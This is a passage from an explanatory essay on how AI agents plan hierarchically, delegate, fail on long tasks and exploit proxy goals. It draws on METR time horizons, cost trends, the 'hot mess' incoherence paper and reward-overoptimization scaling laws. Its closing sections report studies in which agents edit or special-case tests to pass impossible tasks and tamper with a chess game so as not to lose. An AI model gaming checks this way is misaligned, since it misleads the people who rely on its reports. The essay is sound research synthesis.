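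An AI agent's mistakes can have the same effect as the phone calls. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps benefits greatly from checking and saving its work every ten steps, if the checks catch the errors. A much more accurate agent benefits far less but still has to do the extra work of checking.

The checks also provide information. Simon describes a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief would have to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average, but only about 500 settings if a faulty lock clicks whenever a dial is right. A programming agent gets a similar signal when its code passes a reliable test. But the purchasing agent may not know that it picked the right supplier for one part until every delivery has arrived.

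Simon also considered that the world may look hierarchical only because people fail to notice or understand the systems that are not. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, called near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He wrote that links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are difficult to predict in any general way. In the factory's case, people may not know beforehand whether $50 is a safe limit for the ties between groups.

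### Reusing moves and ignoring details

An agent can also shorten a search by combining a sequence of basic moves into a single move, called a macro-operator. Korf (1983) studied programs that learn macro-operators, and he extended this analysis to abstraction in 1987.

Macros make a plan shorter but give the program more choices at each step, so the benefit comes from knowing which few sequences are worth keeping. In the twelve-step problem, a program with three basic moves and five three-step macros has eight choices. If four macros in a row solve the problem, it has to search at most 8^4 = 4,096 sequences of that length. If none of the macros helps, it may have to search 8^12, or about 69 billion. A program with a macro for every possible three-step sequence would have 27 macros. It would save nothing, because 27^4 is 531,441, the same as the number of twelve-step sequences of basic moves.

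With abstraction, the agent first solves a version of the problem that leaves out details, then fills them in. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that this can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, but under assumptions that would be difficult to guarantee in general. A coarse plan can prove unworkable when the agent adds the details. If only one coarse plan in a thousand still works, the agent may have to fill in about a thousand of them.

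The method suits the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can plan the largest disk's move first, then work out how to clear the smaller disks out of its way, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. This makes planning easy, but moving 20 disks still takes 1,048,575 moves. Abstraction reduces the planning a task requires, though carrying out the plan may take as long as before.

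### Options in reinforcement learning

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) brought these ideas into reinforcement learning in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* through what they call options, which are courses of action that may last many steps. Each option has a set of situations in which the agent can start it, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, an agent can start the option of opening a door only when there is a door. It then reaches for the knob and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open.

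In one test of options, an agent moved through a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. It could move one cell at a time, though a third of these moves went in the wrong direction, or use ready-made options that took it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, an agent that planned with these options found the best route from every cell in two rounds of calculation. With single moves, accurate values had spread only two cells from the goal by then.

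Sutton and colleagues then put the goal in the middle of a room. Planning with the hallway options alone could never solve this task, because the options lead only to hallways. Planning with both options and single moves closely approximated the correct values everywhere after four rounds.

A learning experiment gave similar results. Options helped agents reach the goal much sooner at first, wherever it was. But when the goal was inside a room, agents that had only hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that could also make single moves. The agents with only hallway options reached the goal only when they happened to cross it while moving between hallways, and further practice would not have given them a direct route.

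Sutton and colleagues show that a planner with accurate models of its options can achieve the best result those options allow, which may be worse than the best possible result. Keeping the single moves alongside the options removes this limit but gives the planner more choices to consider. They also cite work in which extra options slowed planning.

Hierarchy can help an agent even when it doesn't shrink the search. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared hierarchical agents with flat ones after removing the benefits of better exploration, generalization and transfer. The hierarchical agents still did better because of how they assigned credit for a reward to earlier actions.

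### When hierarchy makes learning cheaper

*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) gives a theorem for how much an agent can save when parts of its environment repeat. The paper describes a robot that collects rubbish in a building whose floors and rooms come in a few standard types. Once the robot learns to clean one room, it can use what it learned in every room of the same type.

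Let S be the number of situations the robot can be in, M the number in the largest room (including its exits), and K the number of room types. The theorem gives an upper limit on the robot's regret, the reward it loses while still learning. After T attempts at the task, this limit grows in proportion to S√T for an ordinary learner and M√(KT) for one that exploits the rooms.

Suppose the building has 10,000 situations, divided into rooms of about 100 situations each, with four types of room. M√K is then 100 × √4 = 200, so the limit on regret is one-fiftieth as high. Because the limit on average regret per attempt is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, the robot needs only about 1/2,500 as many attempts to guarantee the same average. Both limits apply to regret averaged over all the buildings the robot considered possible beforehand, so it might save more or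 less in any one building.

The result holds only if the agent knows from the start how the environment divides into parts and which parts are alike. An agent that had to discover this would need extra experience, which the theorem doesn't account for. The saving is large only if M × K is much smaller than S, so the parts have to be small, repetitive or both.

Planning also requires that the rooms have few exits. To plan inside a room without considering the rest of the building, the robot needs to know how valuable it would be to leave by each door. Wen and colleagues call a list of these values an exit profile. If the robot prepares a plan for each combination of a hundred possible values per door, a room with two doors needs 10,000 plans and a room with five doors needs ten billion. The need for few exits is another form of Simon's condition, since a room with many exits interacts strongly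 with its surroundings.

Splitting the task can still produce an optimal plan. If the robot can be certain which door each plan will lead it through, one exit profile per door is enough, and Wen and colleagues prove that the combined plan is optimal under some simplifying assumptions. Otherwise, the loss is at most the number of exit states in the building multiplied by the worst error that the limited set of profiles causes within a room.

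### How people decide what to ignore

People simplify problems before they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do this well in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They asked 161 people to guide a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles that were always visible. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

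Ho and colleagues compared the answers with a model of an ideal planner that has limited attention. The planner chooses a subset of the obstacles, which they call a construal, and makes the best plan for a maze containing only those obstacles. It then has to follow that plan in the real maze. The value of the construal is

(value of the plan in the real maze) − (number of obstacles considered).

The planner loses one point for each step it takes and one for each obstacle it considers. If ignoring an obstacle would lengthen the route by three steps, the planner should consider it. If ignoring a second obstacle would add only half a step on average, the planner should leave it out and accept a slightly worse route. But if the planner lost only a tenth of a point for each obstacle it considered, it should include the second obstacle too. A smaller penalty for considering obstacles therefore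 makes the best simplification more detailed and brings the plan closer to the optimum.

The model predicted which obstacles people noticed. In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues gave 78 people mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for finding it, and the model also predicted which obstacles these participants remembered. Perception and movement could not fully explain the result, because the model still improved the predictions when the researchers accounted for what people remembered after only looking at the mazes or following a marked trail through them.

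Finding the best simplification can take more work than solving the original problem. Ho and colleagues' program solved the maze for each of the 2^7 = 128 subsets of its seven obstacles, although a single calculation with all seven would have found the best route. They did not claim that people try every subset, and they left open how people find good simplifications.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a model that starts simulating what will happen, checks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object to it only when that object seems likely to matter. The model makes useful predictions from a small subset of the objects, with little extra computation. A purchasing agent could work similarly: it could draft a plan, then read only the contract terms that the plan depends on. The agent could still miss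 a discount that would have suggested a completely different plan.

### AI agents that delegate and summarize

Developers of AI agents now use both abstraction and hierarchical planning. A coordinating agent can give part of a job to a sub-agent, often another copy of the same model, which works from its own instructions and sends back a short report. Agents also compress their context (the text a model can take into account at one time) by replacing a long record of earlier work with a summary.

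Suppose the factory's ten suppliers have two million tokens of catalogues and quotations in total. The coordinator could give each supplier's 200,000 tokens to a different sub-agent and ask for a report of 1,000 tokens. The coordinator would then read only 10,000 tokens. The sub-agents can work at the same time, so the reading takes about a tenth as long, although the factory still pays for all two million tokens to be read.

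This works well if the suppliers' offers are independent. But suppose one supplier gives a discount to customers who use a certain freight company, and another supplier's delivery terms require that company. Each sub-agent sees half of the opportunity and may omit it from its report as a minor detail. The coordinator then can't recover the discount by thinking longer about the ten reports. It has to go back to the catalogues, and nothing in the reports gives it a reason to. If each report has a 5% chance of omitting something important, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are complete.

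A good report would give the best offer for each condition that another supplier might impose, like one of Wen and colleagues' sets of plans. This works for two or three conditions but quickly becomes unmanageable with more, as happened when the robot faced extra doors. Jobs in which every step depends on the details of the one before are also poorly suited to delegation, because each handover can lose information and the sub-agents have to wait for one another.

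Delegation may still help an agent avoid repeating its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that some models made more errors when the record of their earlier work contained errors. A sub-agent that starts with a clean record would avoid this problem, unless the coordinator's instructions contain the same errors.

### When a subgoal becomes a proxy

A subgoal stands in for part of a larger goal, so an agent can pursue it too far. If the coordinator tells one sub-agent to minimize the price of bearings and another to handle freight, the first may choose a supplier with low prices but high freight charges. It then meets its target while the factory pays more overall. This can happen even when the factory's overall goal is correct, because the mistake arises when the coordinator divides that goal into subgoals.

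The rubbish-collecting robot can have the same problem. Suppose it can expect to collect at most 100 pieces of rubbish in the building, each worth one point. One of Wen and colleagues' exit profiles would give it 101 points for leaving a room by a chosen door. This bonus does no harm when the robot can be sure which door it will leave by. But if its movements are uncertain, it will give up ten pieces of rubbish to raise its chance of using the chosen door by ten percentage points, even if the other door is almost as good.

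Sutton and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting the agent abandon an option before finishing it. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of switching, and switches when that is better. They prove that this never makes the agent's overall behaviour worse, provided the values it compares are correct. A coordinator could likewise ask the sub-agent for updates and cancel the search for cheap bearings once freight charges exceed the savings. But the coordinator has to judge progress by the overall goal, and the more closely it supervises each sub-agent, the less work it saves by delegating.

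### More parts or more connections

Whether abstraction helps the gains from cheaper computation grow faster than complexity depends on how tasks grow. If the factory's order grows a hundredfold, from forty parts to four thousand, but discounts and trucks still link only groups of five, the number of plans the agent has to check also grows a hundredfold, from 800,000 to 80 million. Cheaper hardware alone would make up for that in about eleven years. This favours the convergence argument, since even a few extra parts could cancel those hardware gains if the agent didn't divide the order into groups.

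But if the order stays at forty parts and new contracts link them in groups of ten, the agent has 4 × 10^10 plans to check. That is 50,000 times as many as before, and cheaper hardware would take about 27 years to make up the difference. Doubling the size of the groups increases the computation far more than ordering a hundred times as many parts would. The agent could ignore the new links and keep planning in groups of five, but then how far its plan fell short of the optimum would depend on how much those links are worth.

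Simon's account therefore supports both readings. He expected most things to be only weakly connected to most other things, which would let an agent handle very large tasks in small pieces. But if an agent handles forty parts easily, the factory may negotiate more elaborate deals, and suppliers with their own agents can offer prices that depend on everything else in the order. Those changes add connections as well as parts, so they could keep the agent far from the best plan even as its computing budget grows.

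## Whether harder assignments keep AI agents at the limit of their capacity

When an agent gets better at its job, its employer may give it harder work until it struggles again, or may keep the job the same and pay less for it every year, so the agent gradually gains spare capacity. The argument that tasks grow harder as agents improve therefore depends partly on employers' choices. Researchers have tested what agents can do and tracked what they cost, but this is indirect evidence of what work employers assign.

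### The length of task that agents can complete

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks range from small computer operations to research engineering in machine learning, and METR runs each model about eight times.

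In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, compared with 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and under four for the first version of GPT-4. METR had just expanded its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and it had changed another 53. Most of the changes and removals dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks on which a model could easily cheat. How METR scores cheating also affects the horizon.

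The new tasks changed the trend as well as the individual results. The table shows how long the horizon took to double and the yearly growth this implies.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 197 days (3.6-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. In the last row, growth rises from tenfold to seventeenfold a year, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. On the new tasks, estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Anyone who compares the growth of horizons with the fall in computing prices should allow for an error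 of at least this size.

The estimates are least certain for the most capable models. If a model passes almost every task in a set, its time horizon could be twice the length of the longest task or twenty times that length. METR increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR wrote that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so it had to keep building more. The UK's AI Security Institute had the same shortage of long tasks in its cyber tests.

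### From ability to assignment

METR chose these tasks, so a horizon doesn't measure what employers ask for. A sensible employer also wouldn't assign work at the 50% horizon if failures were expensive. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, and never repairs one. The table shows the longest job an employer could then assign at different standards of reliability.

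| Success rate required | Longest job at a horizon of 320 minutes | Longest job at a horizon of 3,200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours 20 minutes | 53 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 43 minutes | 17 hours |
| 95% | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 46 minutes |

Under these assumptions, the agent's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the job's length to the agent's horizon. If the horizon grows tenfold and the factory makes its jobs ten times as long, the agent fails as often as before. If the factory keeps assigning 24-minute jobs instead, the failure rate drops from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 200. Employers can therefore use a better agent to get longer jobs done, to get fewer mistakes, or to get some of each. A bank that checks payments might want fewer mistakes, while a software company that can test its code cheaply might prefer longer jobs.

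An agent can also be at its limit on a job far shorter than its horizon. If an employer requires 99% success, the agent in the middle column can handle jobs of at most five minutes.

### Cheaper results and more expensive runs

Spending is a clue to whether assignments are getting harder, because a buyer who always wanted the same result could pay less each year. Gundlach and colleagues use an example to explain how the price of a fixed score can fall while the cost of running the best models rises. If the price of inference falls tenfold, but a further 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, the better result costs ten times what the old one did before the price fell.

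Progress depended more on higher spending in some tests than in others. On a set of difficult science questions, the best models improved 48% faster than models at constant cost. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise in a year to 73% with growing budgets and to 66% with a fixed budget. The difference in speed was 14% on the mathematics test and 12% on the programming test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming may have gained more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise the cost of each run.

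These comparisons use only five to seven record-setting models per test. The evidence is particularly weak for programming, where the 90% confidence interval for the yearly change in price at a fixed score runs from a rise of about 50% to a 32-fold fall, so the data are consistent with no progress.

The test questions stayed the same, so the rising bills are not evidence of harder assignments. In the earlier model of price and difficulty, a buyer's total spending on a fixed task falls as computation gets cheaper. Spending rose on these tests because larger models and longer reasoning gave developers new ways to get more correct answers by spending more. Computation therefore still limited the best scores.

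A customer may not need the best score. On the mathematics test, a model that cost $0.10 to run scored about as well as a $1 model had three months earlier. A factory satisfied with the earlier score could cut its bill by 90%, while one that always bought the newest top-scoring model would pay more and more.

Zhu found that the average list price of models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, even as the price for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year. Customers who kept paying a typical price therefore got a better model, but not a lower price per token. List prices also don't show whether these customers gave the better model harder work or gave it the same work and had fewer errors to correct.

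The price of a completed job would be more informative, but Zhu's data can't establish whether it rose or fell. Three versions of his index imply yearly changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and each confidence interval includes zero. This is mainly because his source measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to earlier months. He withdrew a result about prices per task from the first version of the paper.

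Zhu lists other limitations that apply even to the price per token. Half of the fall came in two of the eighteen monthly changes. On six of the nine benchmarks he could check, the results also looked as if some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the central estimates of the yearly price fall from 40–59% to 29–32%. His data do not show which range is right.

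Customers' choice of model can also outweigh the trend in prices. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents that work with data, at list prices from 6 October 2026. A basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times as much as with a GLM model, which cost about 5.5 cents. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, prices would take about ten years to fall that far. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. A company's AI bill could therefore rise steeply because its staff switched to a stronger model or a more elaborate set-up, even if their assignments got no harder.

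### Why tests make agents look stretched

Test designers replace a benchmark once models solve it, because scores can't show which model is better if every model gets 100%. This practice also makes agents look as if they are always near their limit.

Suppose an agent solves 95 of the 100 tasks in a test. The designers replace 60 of the solved tasks with harder ones, and the agent solves 10 of these. Its score drops from 95 to 45, although it is no less capable than before. If it improves until it scores 95 again and the designers replace another 60, a chart of its scores would show a drop, a recovery and another drop. But a factory that still uses the agent for the original tasks would see hardly any failures.

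Zhu's scale of capability involves a similar selection. The ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones had to show a minimum spread of scores among models released after mid-2024, which excluded tests on which nearly all recent models do equally well. By one of his measures, three benchmarks in his data had reached their ceiling, with top models scoring within five percentage points of the maximum. The count falls to one if the threshold is two points and rises to six if it is ten. This selection of benchmarks suits his purpose of measuring differences between models, but an employer who wants to know how much routine work agents have mastered would need the tests he left out.

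METR's scale avoids part of the problem by measuring tasks in human working time. Adding a forty-hour task does not change a model's success on five-hour ones, and a five-hour horizon means roughly the same thing before and after. But METR still has to supply tasks long enough for the best models to fail, so its effort also goes into work at the limit of what agents can do.

Employers have no such reason to drop a solved task. The factory still needs its invoices matched to orders every month after the agent first gets them all right. Solved tasks can therefore accumulate in an agent's workload even as they disappear from the tests.

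### Spare capacity on ordinary jobs

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent attempted five coding tasks, each described in eleven ways, with varying amounts of thinking. The agent had capacity to spare on four of the tasks, where it succeeded at or near 100% of the time at almost every setting. More thinking could not have improved those results much, though it still cost money. The tokens the agent wrote made up about 3% of all its tokens but about half of its cost.

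One of the four tasks had an exception, where the agent succeeded 47% of the time when it got only the original problem report and thought briefly. It succeeded 99% of the time with more thinking, and 99.6% of the time across the ten more structured descriptions. Either a clearer assignment or more computation was enough to remove the limit. On the fifth task, the agent had room to improve under every description.

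Five tasks that researchers picked cannot show how common slack is in the economy. Records of actual use come closer, but they usually don't measure it either. Anthropic researchers, for example, analysed millions of conversations with Claude to see which economic tasks people do with it. A list of task types does not show whether the model could have handled something much harder. Token counts have the same weakness, because an agent that sorts a million simple emails may use as many tokens as one that works for days on a research problem.

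To find out whether employers keep agents at their limit, researchers could sample real assignments, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and divide that time by the time horizon of the model that did the work. If the ratio stayed about the same as models improved, assignments would be growing as fast as the models' capacity, while a falling ratio would mean that agents had more capacity to spare. The time an agent works without interruption is a poor substitute for this measure, because slower models take longer to do the same job and users interrupt an agent less often when they trust it.

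Even with good records, the answer could depend on whether we count jobs or spending. Suppose the factory's agent matches ten thousand invoices a month at a cent each and conducts one difficult negotiation that uses $500 of computation. More than 99.9% of its jobs are easy and leave it with plenty of spare capacity, but five-sixths of its budget goes to the one job that pushes it to its limit. For questions of safety, the negotiation probably matters more, because the agent searches hardest there and its mistakes are hardest to foresee.

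### How agents fail on longer work

If employers do lengthen assignments, the way agents fail on them matters. An agent that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes vary might just be unreliable. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure which kind of failure dominates as models grow more capable and tasks get longer.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as its own survival. On the science and general-knowledge questions, each model answered three times with each of ten sets of example questions.

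Their method splits error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its errors have no pattern.

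In the programming tasks, each attempt either passes or fails a given check of the code. If the model passes a check with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence on a single check is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate. It is therefore 90% on a check that the model passes in 27 of 30 attempts and 10% on one that it passes in 3.

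Over many checks of equal weight, the incoherence is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to checks with more failures. A high value therefore means that many of the failures were on checks the agent sometimes passes. This is a reasonable sign that the agent is working near the limit of its ability, because it would nearly always pass easier checks and nearly always fail ones that were far too hard.

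Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of the work for every model and kind of task they tested, and they call this their most robust finding. Because models also reason longer about harder questions, the researchers then compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median had much higher incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same.

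*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, which this comparison cannot rule out. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question seem plausible, while a long one can justify almost any of them. Longer attempts would then produce a wider range of answers because of the nature of the question, whichever model was answering.

Extra computation does not necessarily make errors less consistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The large increase in incoherence appeared in attempts that ran long with the budget unchanged. Some of these may have run long because the reasoning had already gone wrong.

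Combining answers had a more predictable effect. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth. This works when the agent can answer a question ten times before anyone acts on it, but not for the actions themselves, such as placing the factory's purchase orders.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy.

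The second result can occur even when bias and variance both shrink. Suppose a small model's error on hard questions is 0.8, with 0.5 from squared bias and 0.3 from variance. If a larger model cuts squared bias to 0.05 and variance to 0.1, total error falls to 0.15, but the share from variance rises from 38% to 67%.

When an agent with plenty of capacity to spare gets a routine job wrong, it may well make the same mistake next time, so an employer gains more from better instructions or information than from repeated attempts. Repeated attempts may help a great deal on a job at the edge of the agent's ability, if the employer can recognize the right answer among them.

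RobertM argues in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper overstates its findings on model size. By his reading, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most of the experiments. He also objects to the word "incoherent", because a model that almost never errs can score close to 1 on the paper's measure of incoherence, while a rock, which always does the same thing, counts as perfectly coherent. He sees no reason to conclude that a highly capable AI would fail to pursue a goal that conflicts with people's interests.

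The objection to the word "incoherence" is right. On a single check, an agent that passes 99% of the time has an incoherence of 99%, yet nobody would call it a mess. One of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism and said they were studying only how consistent a model's errors are across attempts. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", and its summary describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. This criticism weakens the finding on length less than the finding on size.

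The post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* points out that an agent may fail because it lost track of something it read earlier, never looked for a fact it needed, or weighed the facts badly. Repeating the lost information just before the decision should fix only the first of these. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the incoherence on long tasks, but reports no experiment.

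### Evidence from newer models

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Later studies of reliability measure whether agents give the same result twice, but do not separate bias from variance as Hägele and colleagues did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. This may be because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

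*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested agents five times on each of 87 tasks. An agent passed 24 of the tasks at least once, 12 of them every time and the other 12 in about two-fifths of runs. On a set of 50 tasks, the share with scores that changed between runs ranged from 18% to 46% across models, so consistency depends on the agent as well as the task.

The same agent failed the remaining 63 tasks in all five runs. By the pass-or-fail version of Hägele and colleagues' measure, at least 95% of the agent's error in these results was consistent, which seems to contradict their finding that errors vary more on harder work. The difference comes from how far the tasks exceeded the agent's ability. When work becomes slightly harder, many of an agent's new failures will be on tasks it sometimes completes. When the work is much too hard, the agent will fail every time, and its errors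 will look consistent even if it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

All of these tests also have a known right answer, but real assignments often have only a proxy for one. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen goal, the consistent error from that choice will dominate as the model's other errors shrink. The factory's agent could then become more reliable every year at lowering the invoice total, including in ways that cost the factory money elsewhere.

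## Whether spare capacity or binding limits lead agents to exploit proxies

An agent might lower its invoice total by moving charges onto another department's bill for two opposite reasons. It may have found all the honest savings and kept searching because it had computation left, or the honest savings may have been too hard to find in the hour it had. The slack hypothesis is that agents exploit proxies when the intended task leaves them with spare capacity, and the constraint hypothesis is that they do so when a binding constraint keeps them from achieving the honest result.

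If spare capacity causes the exploitation, the factory should give its agent less computation. If binding limits cause it, a smaller budget would make the exploitation worse, so the factory should give the agent more computation or an easier job.

### When the intended gains run out

The best-known argument for the slack hypothesis is a proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The proof concerns an agent whose proxy counts only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. If the counted attributes compete with the others for resources, an agent that keeps raising the proxy eventually drives every uncounted attribute to its lowest possible value. If that value is low enough, people end up worse off than before the agent started.

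Suppose a supplier has ten hours a week for the factory's order. It spends three cutting costs and three inspecting parts, and wastes four. Let the order's true value be the hours spent cutting costs times the hours spent inspecting, or 3 × 3 = 9. The agent's proxy counts only the hours spent cutting costs. If the agent gets the supplier to move the wasted hours to cost-cutting, the true value rises to 7 × 3 = 21. The next hour has to come from inspection, which lowers the value to 8 × 2 = 16. With all ten hours on cost-cutting, the value is zero.

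The harm in this example starts exactly when the waste is gone, as the slack hypothesis predicts. But the proof covers only where the agent ends up, not the order in which it finds savings. If the supplier will drop its inspections as soon as someone asks for a lower price, while finding the wasted hours takes a long audit, a weak agent will cut the inspections first. The slack hypothesis therefore also requires that honest gains be easier to find than exploits.

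Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how agents' ability affects their exploitation of proxy rewards. They trained agents in four simulated environments with flawed reward functions, varying network size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, true reward dropped sharply once ability passed a threshold.

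A threshold like this would appear if an exploit takes some minimum ability to find or carry out. Agents below the threshold would look well behaved only because they could not use the exploit, so tests on weak agents may be a poor guide to how stronger ones behave. These results show that capacity can enable exploitation, but not that the capable agents had run out of honest ways to improve first.

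### How extra search overshoots

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true performance changes as an agent optimizes a proxy harder. Developers often improve a language model using a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score answers. In this study, a "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained a proxy to imitate it, then optimized a language model's answers against the proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

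The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the divergence, a statistical measure of how far the chosen answers differ from what the model originally produced. The gold score then follows the curve

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β.

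For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 samples to 1,000,000 raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.6. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 1.02 |

Increasing computation a thousandfold past the peak loses about a fifth of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples. If a better proxy halved β, a million samples would still do better than a thousand. Cheaper computation alone therefore worsens this kind of over-optimization only slowly. At Epoch AI's rate of hardware improvement, it would take about 17 years before a budget that now buys a thousand samples could buy a million.

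Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it can move much further from the starting point than sampling can. Reaching d = 10 by sampling would take about 10^44 answers. For reinforcement learning, the curve is d(α − β log d), with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this form also fits methods that train a model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

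Both curves rise before they fall, which agrees with the slack hypothesis. But Gao and colleagues found that larger language models overshot about as much as smaller ones, with a very similar gap between proxy and gold scores and a gold score that peaked at a similar divergence. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited more, but some of their agents had also trained for longer. Longer training is more like moving further along one of these curves than like having a larger model. The 2024 study of direct methods found that models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length, as the constraint hypothesis would suggest.

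More recent work puts the limit in the proxy's training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no benefit. Doubling performance means quadrupling both terms, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. An agent can therefore have computation to spare while too little information about what people want holds back the result. In that case the slack and the binding constraint exist together, in different resources.

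### Tasks with no honest solution

The most direct tests of the constraint hypothesis give agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks from two established benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. Some versions changed the expected result of one test, and others added a test that conflicted with an existing one. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flaw. They could therefore pass only by violating these instructions.

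On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed test and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On self-contained programming puzzles with one changed test, it passed only 2.9%. Agents cheated in ways such as editing tests or writing code that treated the tested cases differently from all others. More capable models generally cheated more often, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

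In another example, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research had language models play chess against a stronger engine, and some models tampered with the game rather than lose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had access to the game's full code and that a language model judged what the agent had done. To show that the engine's strength caused the tampering, researchers would also need to test the models against an engine they could beat honestly.

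In *ImpossibleBench*, failing seemed to make agents somewhat more likely to cheat. Averaged over the models, letting an agent submit repeatedly raised cheating on the conflicting software tasks from 33% to 38%. But agents also learn what the test expects from the feedback on a failed submission, and this information might explain the increase.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, avoided some of this problem by changing the agent's instructions. They gave five models twenty small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Among the three models that cheated, a message about repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. This comparison was exploratory. Their preregistered analysis combined the two kinds of pressure, and the effect was no longer significant after correction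 for multiple tests.

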